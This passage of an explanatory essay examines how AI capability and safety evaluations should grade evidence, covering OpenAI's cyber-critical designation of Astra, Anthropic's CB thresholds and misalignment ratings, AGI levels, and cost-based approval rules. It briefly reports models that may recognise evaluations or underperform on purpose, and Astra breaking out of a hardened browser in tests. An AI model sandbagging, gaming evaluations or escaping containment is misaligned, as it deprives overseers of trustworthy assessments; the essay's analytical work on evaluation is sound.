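| Inconsistency | The model leads by 9 points at one site and 1 point at the other, for unknown reasons. | Down one |
| Indirectness | Every task has a short answer and takes under an hour. The claim covers reasoning in general. | Down one |
| Imprecision | The interval for the average lead runs from 2 to 8 points. | None |
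| Publication bias | Both sites registered their plans and published all their results. | None |

The rating falls from high to low. The evaluators could report that the model very probably beats the average graduate on short tasks like these, but that the evidence for a general advantage in reasoning has low certainty. If they tested only the narrower claim, they would not have to lower the rating for indirectness and could rate the evidence as moderate.

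The three reasons for raising a rating also have counterparts in AI evaluations. A 40-point lead would be hard to attribute to a quirk of one harness. A score that falls steadily as tasks demand more of an ability, as in the curves that Zhou and colleagues fitted, resembles an effect that grows with the dose. And if the harness handicapped the model but the model still scored higher, the known bias strengthens the finding.

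Two careful raters may still disagree about whether a difference between sites should lower the confidence rating by one step or two. If they record their reasons, readers can at least see where they disagree, which a rating of "low" alone would not show.

In practice, published results seldom contain enough information for anyone to rate them. Of the results Reuel and colleagues analysed, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Raters also can't judge consistency when only one party has reported a result, which is nearly always the case. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, so inconsistency is probably also common among results that nobody has repeated.

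### How developers word their findings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities, sorts models into levels. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

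On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. By 18 August, it had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

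OpenAI therefore reported its growing confidence as the evidence came in, and it acted on the weakest of the three statements. By 7 August it was tightening security, pausing internal work that fell short of the new rules, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. But neither the first post nor the last gives a probability. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 3% chance or a 60% chance, so a reader can't tell how much OpenAI's opinion changed between August and September.

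The evidence for the final step was stronger than a benchmark score alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI then built a set of 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. Each attack proves that Astra can carry out that kind of attack at least once. But the threshold refers to many critical systems, so the designation also required a judgement about systems that the post doesn't describe.

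Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Treating a model as having a capability is a decision about precautions, and a company can sensibly make it even when it considers the capability improbable. The phrase therefore may not mean that Anthropic found the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold.

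The CB-2 finding rests largely on a comparison with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for it. Anthropic had acknowledged some uncertainty about the Mythos 5.1 finding, and that uncertainty also applies to the new one. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi describes the same reasoning for another model in the series and finds it sensible, but dislikes that models have saturated the tests of autonomy and that judgement has replaced them. Each further comparison also adds uncertainty. If an evaluator is 90% sure that one model lacks an ability, and 90% sure at each of two later steps that the next model is no more capable, the chance that all three judgements are right is only about 73% if they are independent. Testing the newest model directly would keep this uncertainty from accumulating.

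Anthropic also reports that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with" this. METR (2026) supplied some of that external evidence, based on five tasks and ten business days of access. It assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, but did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A quality rating for this evidence should mention all of these limits, because the phrase "consistent with" leaves them out.

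Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of the company's system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims in words, calling unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing harmful aims in most situations without anyone noticing) "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this rating, and each on its own makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

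Such a combination can be valid. Suppose someone starts from even odds, and each line of evidence alone would lower the probability to 25%, shifting the odds by a factor of three. Four independent lines shift the odds by 3⁴ = 81, and the probability falls to about 1%. If one flaw could explain all four, they provide little more evidence than one, and the probability stays near 25%. One possible shared flaw, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The strength of the conclusion depends mostly on how independent the four lines are, so a reader should look for an argument that they are independent.

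Combining probability and the quality of evidence in one rating also makes changes in that rating hard to interpret. The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5.1 explains that Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Two separate ratings would show whether Anthropic thinks harm has become more probable or is only less confident in its earlier estimate.

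### Declaring AGI, or grading it

The Next Web reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The evidence for efficiency is good, since Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize had warned at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

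The reasoning is the same as for Kaur's attacks on safe and unsafe models. Suppose a true AGI would reach such a score 95% of the time, and a system without general intelligence, built by a strong laboratory in 2026, would reach it 50% of the time. The score then raises the odds that a system is an AGI by a factor of only 1.9. Both percentages are invented, but anyone who considers the score decisive has to argue that a system without general intelligence would very rarely reach it.

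A yes-or-no declaration also depends on the speaker's definition of AGI. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a scale of performance, applied separately to narrow and general systems.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
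| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

To be placed at a given level, a general system has to meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and similar systems at level 1 and judged that no system had yet reached a higher level of general ability. Using this scale is better than declaring that a system is or isn't AGI, because people who disagree about the word can still agree that a system is better than an unskilled person at most things and worse than an expert.

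But these are grades of ability, and an evaluator can be as overconfident about a grade as about a pass, because each boundary between levels is another pass mark. If a model beats 17 of 30 skilled adults, it appears to be at the 57th percentile, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 39% to 73%, so it could be above or below the threshold for Competent. The evaluator could instead report a probability for each level, such as 20% for Emerging, 70% for Competent and 10% for Expert. Morris and colleagues also don't supply a set of tasks, so the sampling problem remains. A single level also hides an uneven profile of abilities, since a system can qualify on "most tasks" while failing badly at the rest.

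### The case for certificates

A pass mark has advantages that confidence scales lack. Anyone can check whether a model solved 160 problems. A law can require a certificate before release, and a court can decide whether a company had one. The company's lawyers would have much more room to argue over "moderate confidence that the model is probably adequate". Graded language can also shift gradually, from "very low" to "low" to "low with some exceptions", without any single change that obliges anyone to act. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical was useful because it required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

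With a certificate, people also commit to a standard before they know who will benefit. Most drivers, pilots and doctors have to pass exams. The pass marks misjudge some borderline candidates, but few people would prefer a system where each candidate negotiates what a confidence rating means.

These advantages apply to the decision, so the ministry can keep them and still grade the evidence. Its certificate would state the decision and the rule behind it. The attached report would give the probability, the quality rating and the reasons for both. A school with weaker pupils might set a stricter standard than the ministry's, which it couldn't do if it knew only that the model had passed.

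The ministry also needs to count every attempt, because a model with a true rate of 77% has about a 62% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

### A threshold derived from the costs of errors

An 80% pass mark on the score treats an approval that turns out to be wrong much like a rejection that turns out to be wrong. The ministry can do better by asking how much each error would cost. Let $P$ be the probability that a model meets the standard, $C_A$ the cost of approving one that doesn't, and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting one that does. Approval has an expected cost of $(1-P)C_A$ and rejection of $P\,C_R$, so approval is the better choice when

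$$P \geq \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R}.$$

If a bad approval and a bad rejection are equally harmful, the ministry should approve a model when $P$ is at least 50%. If a bad approval is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%, and if it is 99 times as harmful, 99%. At the 80% threshold, the ministry should approve the model that solved 168 problems if the evaluator counts only sampling error ($P$ = 92%), but not if the evaluator also counts error from wordings and sites ($P$ = 78%), even though the score and the standard are the same.

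Kaur derives a version of this rule for safety tests that end with no harmful output. If $L$ is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and $O_0$ is the prior odds that the model is dangerous, the test has to multiply those odds by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

or less before release is justified. With $L$ = 100 and even prior odds, $\tau$ is 0.01. When the dangerous model would produce harm on 1% of prompts and the acceptable one on 0.5%, this takes 915 clean prompts. If the rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097. A regulator who started with odds of 1 to 10 against danger would need a shift of only a factor of ten, or 458 prompts in the first case. The rule makes visible how much of the reassurance comes from the test and how much from the prior.

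Kaur also limits what an evaluator may claim after a clean test. The largest benchmark in that comparison has 2,100 prompts. For harm on 1% of prompts, a clean result can support a claim that the odds of safety have risen by a factor of 100. For harm on 0.1%, it can support a claim of a twofold rise but not a tenfold one. For rarer harms, the evaluator may report only an upper bound on the rate. This is stricter than letting each developer choose its own wording, and a regulator could enforce it. The approach assumes that prompts are independent and resemble real use, so even a correctly worded claim could be wrong for users whose behaviour differs from the test prompts.

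Different precautions also warrant different thresholds. Suppose that a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, and that either isolating the model during testing, which causes a loss of 1 unit, or delaying its release, which causes a loss of 20, would prevent that harm. Isolation is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 1%, while delay alone is worthwhile only above 20%. A developer should therefore take precautions with small losses long before it believes a model is dangerous. OpenAI's sequence in August and September fits this pattern. The same reasoning can justify Anthropic's decision to treat a model as having an ability.

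The regulator should set the relative harm of a bad approval and a bad rejection, as part of a decision rule fixed before the results, because the developer has a reason to exaggerate the harm of delay. Nobody knows these harms, but the estimate doesn't have to be exact. If the parties agree only that a bad approval does between 2 and 10 times as much harm as a bad rejection, the threshold lies between 67% and 91%. A model at 95% is then approved and a model at 50% is not, wherever the threshold falls in that range. For a model between 67% and 91%, the rule can require testing on another 800 problems, so that the parties don't have to argue about the exact ratio.

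### Stating and defending the assumptions

Every probability in such a rule depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, with review by outside experts. They also propose that development stop if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or the developer can't justify the assumptions well enough.

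They list three assumptions behind a finding that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability. The evaluators must have thought of every way the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be necessary steps toward that harm, so that a model that fails them can't cause it by another route. And the evaluators must have got the model to show everything it can do. Forecasts about the next model need more assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous ability does.

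Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend the first three when the worry is human misuse, because evaluators can try to match what criminals know. They see no current way to defend them when the worry is harm that a model causes by itself, because the model might find a route that no person considered, or underperform on purpose.

Declaring these assumptions shows readers where a finding could be wrong, and is most valuable when an evaluator reports that an ability is absent. Anthropic argues that the weaknesses of Opus 5.5 limit its ability to replace scarce experts. That supports the CB-2 finding only if someone making a new weapon would need the skills the model lacks, and if better prompts or tools wouldn't remove the weaknesses. OpenAI's finding about Astra needs fewer assumptions of this kind, because the model carried out the attacks.

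The demand to stop development is harder to accept in full. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so the rule would halt a lot of work whatever the test results. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be harmful enough may welcome that, and the cost formula would support their view. Others can reply that "adequately justified" is itself a pass mark, subject to the same two errors as any other, and that its level should also depend on how harmful each error would be.

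A graded alternative gives each assumption a probability. Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure that a model lacks an ability if the elicitation was adequate, but only 50% sure if it wasn't. If the chance that it was adequate is 80%, the overall probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86.$$

An outside reviewer who puts that chance at 50% would get about 73%. Given this difference, the two of them should next try harder to elicit the ability. Running the same test on more items could raise the 95%, but it would not resolve the disagreement.
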